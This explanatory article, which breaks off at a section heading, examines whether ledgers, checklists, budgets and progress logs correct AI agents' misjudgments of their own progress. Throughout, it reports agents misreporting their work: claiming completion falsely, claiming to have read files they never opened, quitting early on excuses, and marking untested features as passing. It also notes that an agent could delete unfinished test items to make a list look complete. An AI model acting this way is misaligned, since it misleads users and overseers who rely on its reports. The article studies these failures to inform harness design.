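# Do External Records Correct AI Agents' Misjudgments of Their Own Work?

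## What the records are and which errors they are meant to catch

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that works toward a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Tools let it run programs, search the web, edit files or change databases. People now leave agents alone for hours with jobs such as rewriting a codebase or clearing a backlog, and the agents often overestimate or overstate how much they have done. Partly to correct this, developers give agents external records, which are structured accounts of the task kept outside the model's own reasoning, such as ledgers, checklists, budgets and progress logs. It is disputed whether these records do correct agents, and the answer depends on details of how an agent runs.

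### How a run proceeds and how it ends

A language model by itself only turns one text into another. The software around it, called the harness, makes it an agent by running it in a loop, supplying tools and deciding what text it sees. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the user's request and some standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a request to run a tool or a message to the user. If it outputs a tool request, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, perhaps hundreds of times for a single user request. The run ends when the model outputs a message instead, typically one saying that it has made the change the user wanted.

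An agent usually ends its run with a message claiming that the work is finished, and nothing in the basic loop checks that claim against the work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight booking. The transcript, the full log of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, may end with the agent saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

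The agent also has a limited view of its own past. Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text that it can handle in one call, and a long run can fill it. Codex then compacts the conversation by summarising the relevant information and dropping less relevant details, according to OpenAI's *Prompting*, a guide for Codex users. Other harnesses start a new session instead. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

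An agent with a hundred invoices to enter has to keep track of which ones it has entered, whether the accounting system accepted them, how much time or money remains, and whether the job is finished. The evidence appears in the transcript, but compaction may have removed some of it. Because the agent's own message ends the run, a mistake about any of these points can make it stop too early or too late.

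### Misjudging, stopping and misreporting

A self-assessment error is a gap between what an agent believes or reports about its progress or success and what is true. The term covers three faults, and a record that corrects one may not correct the others.

One error the records are meant to catch is an agent's wrong estimate of its progress or success. An engineer at Anthropic who built harnesses for multi-hour programming jobs found that agents asked to grade their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a person would call it mediocre. This was most pronounced in design, where no test can determine whether the work is good, but agents also showed poor judgment on tasks with checkable results. This is a practitioner's observation, reported without a count of how often it happened.

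Another error is stopping too early. The same engineer describes "context anxiety", in which some models start wrapping up when they judge that they are near the limit of their context window. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) reports "agentic laziness", in which an agent given a task with many parts finds an excuse to stop partway, such as that it is getting late. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), web-search agents quit with most of their allowed searches unused, either because they were satisfied with an answer or because they had concluded that they were stuck. Agents can also make the opposite error and continue without making progress, repeating work they have already done.

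The third fault is a final report that does not match what happened, which researchers define in different ways. *MCAIR* (2026) compares two yes-or-no judgments. φ_exec is 1 if the log of the run supports the conclusion that the agent completed the request, and φ_report is 1 if the final report claims or strongly implies completion. The report is unfaithful when φ_report is greater than φ_exec. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) say an agent overclaims when its final response reports work that its own transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. Applying this test does not require judging the agent's intent or the quality of the delivered work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) instead defines "false success" as a mismatch between the agent's claim of completion and the state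 of the environment.

The same run can pass by one measure and fail by another. If an agent skims half the files, reports having read them all, and happens to deliver a sound review, it has overclaimed, but inspecting the review would turn up no errors. If a payment fails silently after the tool returns a normal-looking confirmation, the agent's report of success is false, but nothing in its transcript contradicts it. An agent can also stop too early but report honestly, as when it quits after 60 invoices and says so.

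### Four kinds of record

The samples below are invented, and all belong to one job, the entry of 100 supplier invoices in an accounting system.

A **ledger** holds an entry for each fact or unit of work, along with its status.

```
INV-041   submitted       accepted   receipt R-7730
INV-042   submitted       rejected   supplier tax number missing
INV-043   not submitted
```

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early design, a Microsoft system of cooperating agents in which a lead agent, the Orchestrator, keeps two ledgers. It first fills a task ledger with verified facts, facts to look up, facts to work out, educated guesses and a plan. Then, at every step, it writes a progress ledger by answering five questions: whether the request is satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and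 what instruction that agent should get. A counter rises each time the answers indicate a loop or a stall. Once the counter passes two, the Orchestrator reflects on what went wrong and revises the plan.

A **checklist** is a list of steps with a mark against each.

```
[completed]     Export the list of open invoices
[in progress]   Enter invoices 001 to 100
[pending]       Send a summary to the accounts team
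```

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has tools for such a list. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent creates an item as pending, changes it to in progress when it starts the work, and marks it completed when the work succeeds. Codex has a similar built-in tool for updating a plan. How much progress the list shows depends on how finely the agent divides the job. In the sample, one line covers a hundred invoices, so the list looks the same after three invoices as after ninety.

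A **budget** shows what the agent has spent and what it has left.

```
Submissions used: 100     Submissions remaining: 30
```

Liu and colleagues' Budget Tracker appends a block much like this after each tool response, with a line for every tool and a reminder to make the best use of what remains. What the agent should do depends on the unit the budget counts. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes one budget that counts steps and another that counts every call, even a look at the documentation. Under the step budget, an agent can batch several calls into a block of code and use only one step. Both budgets measure only how much the agent has used, so it can use up either one without making progress.

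A **progress log** is a running account in prose, written mainly for whoever picks up the job next.

```
Session 2. INV-042 rejected: supplier tax number missing.
Resubmitting it unchanged fails. Look the number up in the
supplier file first.
```

Mishra-Sharma had an agent keep a log over several days while it wrote a program that predicts properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. He says a good log covers current status, completed tasks, accuracy at key checkpoints, known limitations, and failed approaches with the reasons they failed. If the failed approaches aren't recorded, later sessions try them again. The log is mainly meant to carry information from one session to the next, and any correction of the agent's self-assessment is a by-product.

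### Who writes, on what evidence, and with what force

Two records that look identical can work quite differently. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) built several versions of one record for the same assigned projects. The differences between these versions suggest three questions to ask about any record's design.

Records differ in who writes the entries. In one version, called a self-ledger, the agent adds lines to its replies marking each step done, cancelled or still to do, and the harness shows those lines back to it every turn. The agent also writes the entries in Claude Code's checklist. In other versions, a separate module tracks the status of each step. The harness nearly always keeps the budget, since it runs the tools and can count the calls.

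Records differ in the evidence they require for an entry. The self-ledger accepts the agent's word, while Zhang and colleagues' module requires a receipt, meaning evidence produced by carrying out the step. In their test, the agent books each step by writing a line with that step's completion code and the current work-order number. Only a valid booking marks the step as done, so claiming completion or reusing an old receipt doesn't change its status.

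Some records are only shown to the agent, while others can block its actions. A harness can display a checklist and let the agent decide how to use it. It can also use the record to instruct the agent, for instance by telling it that a step is already done, but the agent can still disobey. Or it can put a gate between the agent and its tools that refuses any action the record does not allow. Workflow engines, the conventional software that companies use to run multi-step processes, have long required receipts and enforced the order of steps, but a developer has to define those steps in advance. Zhang and colleagues' module compiles them from the user's instructions. Even a strict gate can refuse an action but cannot force one, a limit that Zhang and colleagues take from the older theory of security monitors.

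A design can keep an agent from stopping early and still rely on the agent's own word that the work is complete. The "Ralph loop", which Mishra-Sharma recommends against agentic laziness, sends the agent back to work whenever it claims to have finished and asks whether it really has. In his example, the loop runs for up to 20 rounds or until the agent writes "DONE". Codex's Goal mode also relies on the agent's judgment, since Codex itself decides whether the task is complete, using the text of the goal as the criterion.

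### Counting verified work

For jobs with a target number, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, give definitions precise enough to compute. Let N be the number of items the user asked for and D the set of distinct items the agent has submitted, so that a repeat adds nothing to D. A verifier V, a check outside the agent and usually a program, returns V(x) = 1 if it accepts item x and 0 if it does not. The verified count is then

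$$\text{valid} = |\{x \in D : V(x) = 1\}|$$

and the job is complete if and only if valid ≥ N. A *false completion* is a final action that claims completion while valid < N. If the agent gives up below the target without claiming to be done, or turns to the user with a question, Cai and colleagues call it *premature stopping*. For an agent that states a number, they define the reported-count error as

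$$\frac{|\text{reported} - \text{valid}|}{\max(1, N)}$$

where the maximum only guards against division by zero.

In an invented version of the invoice example, a user asks an agent to process 100 invoices. The agent makes 100 submissions, reports that it has processed 100 invoices, and stops. Ten of the submissions repeat invoices it had already sent, which leaves 90 distinct invoices, and the accounting system rejects 8 of those. The verified count is 82, so the run is a false completion, and the reported-count error is |100 − 82| / 100 = 0.18. Of the 18 outstanding invoices, the agent never sent 10 and needs to fix 8.

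A ledger with one entry per invoice number would expose each repeat as it happened. A checklist with a line for each invoice would also reveal the problem, because ten lines would still be open at the end. The three-line checklist above would not show the repeats. The budget could even reinforce the mistake, since 100 submissions used looks like 100 invoices processed.

The ledger shows the correct count of 82 only if the agent marks each invoice done after receiving the accounting system's receipt. If the agent marks invoices done when it submits them, the ledger will show 90, and trusting that figure will reduce the agent's error only from 0.18 to 0.08. The progress log records why the eight invoices were rejected, so that a later session does not resubmit them unchanged.

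Records could also correct a mistaken decision to stop. With 82 on the ledger, a gate could refuse the final message and return the number outstanding. If the agent had stopped because it thought its allowance was gone, the budget line would show that 30 submissions remain, enough for the missing 18 with 12 left over. If the allowance really were exhausted, the agent should end by reporting 82. That report would have an error of zero even though the job was unfinished, because the formula measures only the accuracy of the reported number. The formula also doesn't distinguish overreporting from underreporting. A report of 64 would score 0.18, the same as a report of 100, so Cai and colleagues have a separate term, *progress inflation*, for reports above the verified count.

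All of these calculations assume a verifier that can check each item while the agent is working. An accounting system can do this, but for a design or an essay there may be no verdict until a person looks at the finished work.

### Three positions

One position is that keeping a record is enough to correct an agent's misjudgments, because a model that can see what it has done and what remains will adjust. Liu and colleagues hypothesised this about budgets. A second position is that a record helps only when something other than the agent checks it, because an agent that misjudges its work will copy the misjudgment into the record. The third is that capable models need little bookkeeping. Anthropic's Claude Code now partly reflects this view, since by default it withholds its checklist tools from newer models on the ground that they keep track of multi-step work without a written list.

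## How far agents misjudge their progress and success

All three positions accept that agents tend to overrate their work, though they disagree about the remedy. Researchers measure this tendency by asking an agent how likely it is to succeed, or how much it has finished, and comparing the answer with the outcome. The agent's estimate may differ from its final report, which can be false for other reasons.

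### Bias and discrimination

Let $p_i$ be the probability of success that an agent states for task $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Over $n$ tasks, its overconfidence is the mean estimate minus the success rate:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)$$

A related figure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups the estimates into bands, such as 70–79% and 80–89%, and averages the gap between stated and actual success across the bands, giving more weight to those with more tasks. To measure whether the agent can tell good work from bad, which neither figure does, researchers use AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

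If an agent estimates an 80% chance of success on each of 100 tasks and completes 30, it is overconfident by 50 percentage points. Its AUROC is 0.5 because it gave the same estimate for the tasks it completed and the tasks it failed. Anyone who knows its track record can subtract the 50 points, but the corrected estimates still won't show which 70 tasks failed. A record has to include that information for the agent to know which work to redo.

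### Estimates before, during and after a task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected estimates at several points in the life of a coding task. They drew 100 problems at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose fixes run to 107 lines on average, and had three models attempt them. A fresh instance of the same model then gave the estimates. It could read the code but not run it. Before the attempt it saw only the problem and the repository, during the attempt it also saw the agent's steps so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch. These were the mean estimates:

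| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After reading the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After searching the patch for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | 35% | 22% | 27% |

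Gemini 3 Pro had the widest gap between estimated and actual success after the work was done. It gave the finished patches a 77% chance of being right, but only 22% of them were. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

Reading the patch did not help the models tell successes from failures. AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58 after the attempt, slightly worse than the 0.53 to 0.64 before any code existed, though with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. In one case, the estimator gave a 45% chance of success before the attempt because the fix depended on the exact name of a browser setting that the agent might not know. After seeing a plausible-looking patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

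Confidence fell during the runs, most of all for Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimates ended up below its true success rate. Estimates fell about as far on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed, so the drop did little to distinguish them. The doubt also disappeared once the estimator could see a finished patch.

In this design, the instance that makes the estimate is never the one that did the work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked the working agent itself. They had five OpenAI models and five Claude models work through 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software problems. After every tool call, they told the agent in a status message how many of its 70 calls it had used and asked for the probability that it would resolve the issue. They also told the agents that the test measured the accuracy of these estimates,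 not success at the task.

Barkan and colleagues found that every model was overconfident and that all the Claude Sonnet models grew more so as they worked, though the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agents learned more about each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

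Such percentages do predict what agents do in at least one setting. In another of their experiments, agents chose whether to accept paid coding contracts, and their choices closely followed their own stated odds. They accepted when the odds were above some threshold and declined when they were below it.

Agents doing research on the web also overestimate their success, but their confidence is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer hard research questions and state their confidence at every step. Halfway through, mean confidence was 77%, while the success rate was 31%. By the end, mean confidence had fallen to 65%, still more than 30 points too high. But final confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a mean AUROC of 0.85, and restarting the runs that ended in low confidence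 raised accuracy.

That is far better than the near-chance scores on SWE-bench Pro. The difference between research and coding does not seem to explain the gap, because final AUROC was still 0.79 to 0.87 when Li and colleagues repeated the test on command-line tasks. A likelier reason is that these agents had just run the searches or commands themselves, while the estimators in Kaddour's study could only read. Evidence from execution may help an agent rank its work even when it does little to reduce the bias.

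### Progress judged with the evidence in view

An agent's estimate of success is partly a forecast, so it can be wrong even if the agent has judged its work so far correctly. Progress so far is a matter of fact, and *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents judge it correctly. Eight models that accept images, from the GPT-6 and 6.1, Claude 5.5, Gemini 3.8, DeepSeek V4.1 and MiMo 2.6 families, controlled a body in simulated homes and attempted the same 100 tasks, such as washing its face and then eating bread.

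A run lasted at most 15 rounds. In each round, the model received a picture, a text description of its own state and the objects in sight, and a history of all its actions, reasons and self-assessments so far. It then had to list which task requirements were currently satisfied, and the evaluator compared this list with the simulator's state. In about half the runs, the simulator interfered without telling the model, for instance by making the agent drop what it was holding.

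In the later stages of a run, all eight models overestimated how much of the task was complete, by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. The error was smaller early on, perhaps because most requirements are still unmet then and an agent that reports no progress is usually right. Later, the agent has to check whether its newest action worked and whether earlier results still hold.

Forecasts of the final outcome moved in the opposite direction, starting at near-complete success and falling as the run went on. Every model's assessment after the run was more accurate than its forecast beforehand, but these final assessments still generally overestimated how much the model had completed.

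Yang and colleagues also looked at steps where a model reported progress although nothing relevant had changed. In 71.3% of GPT-6 Luna's cases, it had counted work on the wrong object as progress. One agent that was supposed to eat bread ate an eggplant and reported progress with 96% confidence. GPT-6.1 Terra more often handled the right object without meeting the requirement. In other cases, models counted opening a cupboard to look for something as progress, or took credit for a condition that was already met.

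Models missed setbacks too. One concluded from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread, although the bread was in plain view on the floor and the model's hunger reading had not changed. DeepSeek's model picked up a mop, dropped it when the simulator interfered, and reported with 99% confidence that the last step had changed nothing.

### Whether newer models judge themselves better

The models in EmbodiedMonitor are recent, so the bias has persisted beyond the models of 2025, but it is less clear whether it is shrinking. In preliminary tests in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt programs from the compiled version and its documentation, then scored their own work from 0 to 100 without seeing the hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by 20 points on average. Of the next two models, GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overestimated its score, sometimes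 giving itself a score in the mid-90s for a run that earned less than 50%, while Claude Opus 5 mostly underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points.

Opus 5 is the clearest exception in this literature, but it scored 96.8% on these tasks, which leaves little room to overrate a typical run. When both newer models had to rebuild the programming language PHP, their estimates of their own scores were around 70%, but their actual scores were 7% and 14.5%.

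Calibration also differed by developer in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a 2026 audit of question-answering agents. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried in other material.

The largest gap between predicted and actual success comes from the hardest work. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometry that it had at least an even chance of solving. Of these, 87 were clearly stated and still open. The model's forecasts for them averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. Letting the model choose the problems probably exaggerates the gap, because a model with unreliable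 estimates tends to pick problems it overrates. The forecasts were still useful for ranking the problems, as the model solved 4 of the 17 it had rated at 75% or above and 5 of the other 70.

More capable models are not always better calibrated. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) found that the large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its chances of success on command-line tasks by 13 to 15 points, while two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. However, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a frontier model was more accurate than a 32-billion-parameter model on the same questions but worse calibrated.

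When Suvarna and colleagues moved to a harder set of tasks, every model lowered its estimates, but by less than its success rate fell. This pattern fits most of these results. If it holds in general, a new model will look well calibrated on tasks it has mastered and overconfident on tasks near the limit of its ability, where people most want to know whether a long job has succeeded. Comparable self-scores for stronger models are scarce. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but on how they judge and use time.

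### Lost information or lenient judgment

An agent can overrate its work because of lost information. For example, compaction may have dropped the line showing that the accounting system rejected invoice 42, or the agent may have missed that line among thousands of others. An agent can also overrate its work because of lenient judgment, which means it sees the evidence but reads it too generously, such as by treating a submitted invoice as accepted. A record can restore missing information, but it may not help an agent that misreads it.

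Agents misjudge their work even when they have all the information, which suggests that lost information is not the main cause. The models in EmbodiedMonitor had the full history of a short run, yet their estimates of progress got worse as the run went on. The research agents in Li's study also misjudged their work, although their context was never compacted. In an extreme case from Suvarna and colleagues, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded in one of 32 attempts at a server task but scored 31 of them as successes when it reviewed the transcripts.

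Agents also judge the same evidence differently depending on what they are asked to do. Kaddour and colleagues had standard reviewers assess whether a patch was correct, and told others to find bugs in it before giving an estimate. Looking for bugs first cut overconfidence by 13 to 15 points and gave the lowest calibration error of the prompted methods for all three models. In one task where the patch failed, the standard reviewer saw a small, sensible-looking addition and estimated an 85% chance that it was correct. The reviewer told to find bugs followed the data further, noticed that a later function would drop the new field, and estimated 25%.

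The instruction to look for bugs affected the models differently. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by the same amount on good and bad patches, a correction that a formula fitted to past outcomes could make more accurately. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 lowered their estimates more on bad patches, which suggests that they found real faults, although the sample is too small to be sure. Looking for bugs cost about twice as much per task, and the estimates were still 20 to 40 points too high.

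Models judge work even more leniently when it appears in their own side of a conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write software fixes and rate their correctness. When a fix appeared in the user's message in a fresh conversation, the ratings separated passing from failing fixes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC fell to 0.92 when the same fix appeared as the model's own previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the fix in a single response. The models inflated their ratings most for incorrect fixes.

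Such favouritism might help explain why the Sonnet models grew more confident while judging their own runs, whereas the fresh instances in Kaddour's study grew less confident, though the two studies differ in many other ways. It cannot fully explain overconfidence, because the fresh instances were overconfident too. In a small comparison, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both rated GPT's patches above Gemini's, and that both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

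Training can also reduce the error without giving the agent more information about its task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a small agent trained with rewards for confidence that matched the outcome. The agent's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before.

These results don't rule out that lost information causes misjudgments on longer jobs, because most of the runs were short, lasting 15 rounds, 70 tool calls or about a quarter of an hour. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), as workloads grew about sixteenfold, the share of goals that agents completed fell from 90.4% to 46.8%, and agents increasingly stopped with most of the work undone and most of their tool allowance unused. Losing track of a long job could explain this, but longer jobs are also harder, and the result does not separate the two explanations. Comparing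 an agent's estimates of its progress just before and just after compaction could separate them, but none of these studies does so.

The contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues comes closest to testing whether an external record corrects an agent's misjudgments. Each agent was offered nine contracts in sequence, on average half of them within its ability. It could see its past submissions and whether each had passed the tests, and the instructions told it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Every model still overestimated its chance of success, and GPT-4.1's estimates barely changed. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only somewhat, but it learned to turn down far more contracts, and its profits rose. An accurate, independently checked record therefore corrected the estimates only partly, and in some models it affected decisions more than estimates.

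A history that includes the agent's own assessments can make its misjudgments worse. The models in EmbodiedMonitor saw their earlier self-assessments every round. When a false report of progress coincided with a revised forecast, predicted completion rose by 30.6 points on average and forecast accuracy fell by 27.3. A plain log of actions would not have helped the agent that ate the eggplant, because it had eaten something. It needed an entry for the bread, based on the bread's actual state.

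## The case that keeping a record corrects the agent

Agents often overrate work that they can see in full, so it isn't obvious why keeping a record would help. The simplest answer is that on a long job the agent can no longer see everything. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), which describes a team of agents for mathematical research, makes this case for its task ledger. Each entry lists an identifier, a description, the agent responsible and the current status. The lead agent can look up the state of the work there instead of relying on what the paper calls "fallible conversational memory".

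A record can also replace one vague question with many narrow ones. An agent asking "Am I done?" has to rely on an overall impression, which tends to be too favourable when the result looks plausible, whereas "Has the accounting system accepted invoice 42?" has a definite answer. The wording of a question affects how models judge the same evidence, as Kaddour and colleagues found when they told reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate. *MechMath Agent Team* states that fixed fields prevent agents from using ambiguous language to fabricate progress. However, only the lead agent can write to that system's ledger, so any protection may come from that restriction.

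Finally, a record can set the standard of success before work begins. An agent that decides what counts as finished only after doing the work can settle for whatever it has produced. Anthropic's guide to prompting the Claude 4 models advises developers to have the model write its tests before it starts and keep them in a structured file. For research tasks, the guide also recommends tracking confidence levels in the progress notes "to improve calibration", but it gives no data on whether this works.

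### Solving more tasks without judging them better

A record can help an agent finish more work without making it a better judge of that work. Suppose an agent attempts 100 jobs and claims to have finished all of them, but has finished only 30. After its developer adds a checklist, the agent forgets fewer steps and finishes 50, but still claims all 100. False claims of completion have fallen from 70 to 50, and the gap between claimed and actual success has shrunk by 20 percentage points. But the agent's claims haven't changed, and a reader still can't tell from them which jobs failed.

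If the checklist had improved the agent's self-assessment, the agent's claims would vary with the outcome, and it would report some of the 50 unfinished jobs as unfinished. A cleaner test would give the same half-finished job to two sessions of one model, one with the record and one without it, and ask each how much work remained. Because the job would be identical, a consistent difference in accuracy would have to come from the record. Neither Microsoft's Magentic-One nor Anthropic's harness for long coding jobs, the two designs most relevant to this argument, comes with a test like this.

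### Magentic-One's ledgers

Microsoft released Magentic-One in November 2024. Its Orchestrator directs four workers, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. In the main configuration, the Orchestrator and all the workers that use a model ran on GPT-4o. GPT-4o is far weaker than current models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

One of the tests was GAIA, a set of 465 multi-step questions with short answers that a program can check. One question asks which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The Orchestrator would start its task ledger by separating what it knows from what it needs. It would list the birthplaces as facts to look up and the distances as facts to work out from coordinates. It might also enter Honolulu as an educated guess for the westernmost city. Because the ledger labels this as a guess, the agents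 can fall back on it if they get stuck or run out of time.

The Orchestrator then adds a plan that assigns steps to the workers, though no agent has to follow it exactly. The Orchestrator uses the task ledger and the conversation so far to answer the progress ledger's five questions. If the browsing agent keeps opening the same unhelpful page, the Orchestrator should notice the repetition, and the stall counter goes up.

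When repeated stalls trigger a new plan, the Orchestrator also updates the task ledger with what the team has learned. All the agents then clear their contexts, which removes the clutter of the failed attempt, while the ledger keeps the useful facts for the next one. The run ends when the team reaches a limit on time or attempts, or when the Orchestrator decides, without any outside check, that the request is satisfied.

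To measure this machinery's contribution, Fourney and colleagues replaced the Orchestrator with a simpler one and ran the team on GAIA's 165 validation questions. Performance fell by 31%. This must be a relative drop, because the full GPT-4o system answered only about 32% of GAIA's test questions correctly. Removing a single worker instead reduced performance by between 21% and 39%.

Besides lacking the ledgers, the simpler orchestrator made no plan, did not check for loops and gave the workers no explicit instructions. It only chose which agent should speak next. A browsing agent told to find the presidents' birthplaces will probably do better than one that has to infer its job from the conversation, with or without a ledger. The 31% therefore measures the combined effect of all these differences.

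It is fair to treat these parts as belonging together, because the plan sits in the task ledger and the Orchestrator produces each instruction by answering a question in the progress ledger. The experiment then shows that a structured routine for planning and delegating helped the team answer more questions. Because it scored only the final answers, it doesn't show whether the Orchestrator became better at judging if an answer was right.

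The error analysis is more relevant to self-assessment. Fourney and colleagues had GPT-4o read the full system's logs, write a post-mortem for each task and sort the problems into categories. The most common problem was persisting with actions that did not work, such as repeating a failed search without changing the query, and the second was marking tasks as complete without enough verification. The progress ledger makes the Orchestrator consider repetition and completion at every step, yet both errors still occurred. The ledgers may have made them rarer, but the analysis cannot show whether they did, because it did not include the simpler orchestrator.

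If a record works mainly by restoring lost information, it should help most on long tasks. Fourney and colleagues suggest that Magentic-One's overhead is more worthwhile on tasks with many steps, but their comparisons with rival systems gave mixed results. On AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web questions, Magentic-One trailed the best rival on easy questions and led it on hard ones. On GAIA, the configuration that also used OpenAI's o1-preview model was slightly ahead on the easiest questions and behind on the hardest. The rivals also differed from Magentic-One in many ways besides how they kept records.

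Making an agent report its progress can also do harm. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) cites earlier work in which prompting agents for progress percentages during a task hurt their performance. It also cites a system in which an agent repeatedly judged its own work and accepted stagnation as improvement. In the paper's own test, requiring agents to write a progress marker introduced a new way for runs to fail. A missing marker stopped 22.7% of runs, while a premature claim of completion stopped 1.6%.

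### Anthropic's feature list

Anthropic built its harness partly to correct self-assessment errors, so the harness tests the argument more directly than Magentic-One does. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes running Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop with a brief request, such as to build a clone of Anthropic's chat website. The agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway through a feature, so the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, a new session would see that much of the site already existed and declare the job done. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them properly.

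The harness begins with a first session called the initializer. It writes a script that starts the application, a progress file and a list of everything the finished application should do. For the chat website, this list had more than 200 features, and the initializer marked every one as failing. It also makes the first entry in git, a tool that stores each version of the code with a message describing the change. Anthropic calls the initializer a separate agent, but it has the same tools and system prompt as the later coding agents and differs only in its first user prompt.

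Each item in the list contains a description, the steps for testing it and a field for the result. An invented entry for the invoice job would look like this:

```
{
  "description": "Invoice 042 is in the accounting system",
  "steps": [
    "Open the supplier's account",
    "Find invoice 042",
    "Compare the amount with the original"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

A coding agent may change only the last field. The prompt includes a strong warning against removing or editing tests, since an agent could otherwise make the list look complete by deleting unfinished items. The list is in JSON, a strict format for structured data, because Anthropic found that the model was less likely to inappropriately change or overwrite a JSON file than one in Markdown, a looser format for notes. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (AI Engineer, 2026), a write-up of a talk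 by two Anthropic staff, points out that destructive edits are still possible with JSON.

Every later session follows the same routine:

1. The agent confirms which directory it is in, then reads the progress file and the git history.
2. It reads the feature list and picks the most important feature that still fails.
3. It starts the application and checks that the basics work. On the chat website, it opens a new chat, sends a message and waits for a reply.
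4. It builds the chosen feature and tests it in a browser, as a user would.
5. If the feature works, it changes "false" to "true".
6. It saves the code in git and adds a summary to the progress file.

This routine gives a new session a good reason not to declare the project complete too soon. If 120 of 200 features are still marked "false", the agent does not need to judge whether the website looks finished. The list also protects against the agent lowering its standard as it works, because the initializer set the standard before any code existed.

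However, the agent still has to judge whether each feature works, and the list did not make it good at this. Anthropic found that, without explicit instructions, Claude would change the code and run some tests but miss that the feature did not work from end to end. Anthropic then gave the agent tools for controlling a browser and told it to test as a human user would. Anthropic says that performance improved dramatically, because the agent could now find bugs that were not obvious from the code. In this case the agent corrected its judgments using new evidence from the browser, and the list stored the results. The agent still could not see the browser's built-in alert windows through its testing tool, so features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

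Anthropic published no figures for any of these improvements. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), a summary of the work, notes that completion rates, bug rates, costs and baseline comparisons are missing. Anthropic also didn't report how often agents declared the work finished too soon, either before or after they had the list.

Even if premature endings did become rarer, the list might not be the only reason. Anthropic later said that clearing the context between sessions was essential to the earlier harness, because context anxiety made Claude Sonnet 4.5 rush to finish. The written record made these resets possible by carrying the state of the work across them. But an agent may have stopped rushing because its context was fresh, not because it had read that 120 features were failing.

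The same account describes self-evaluation as a problem that Anthropic had not previously addressed. Applications from the earlier harnesses often looked impressive but had real bugs when someone tried to use them, so Anthropic added a separate agent to evaluate the work. Its engineers therefore did not think the feature list had fixed the agent's lenient judgment, though they still had agents work through a job in pieces and pass on written notes.

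Fixing the standard early also has a drawback. According to AI Engineer, the initializer could list hundreds of features and so force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. An agent working through such a list may report its progress accurately and still be wrong about whether it has built what the user wanted.

### Records in everyday use

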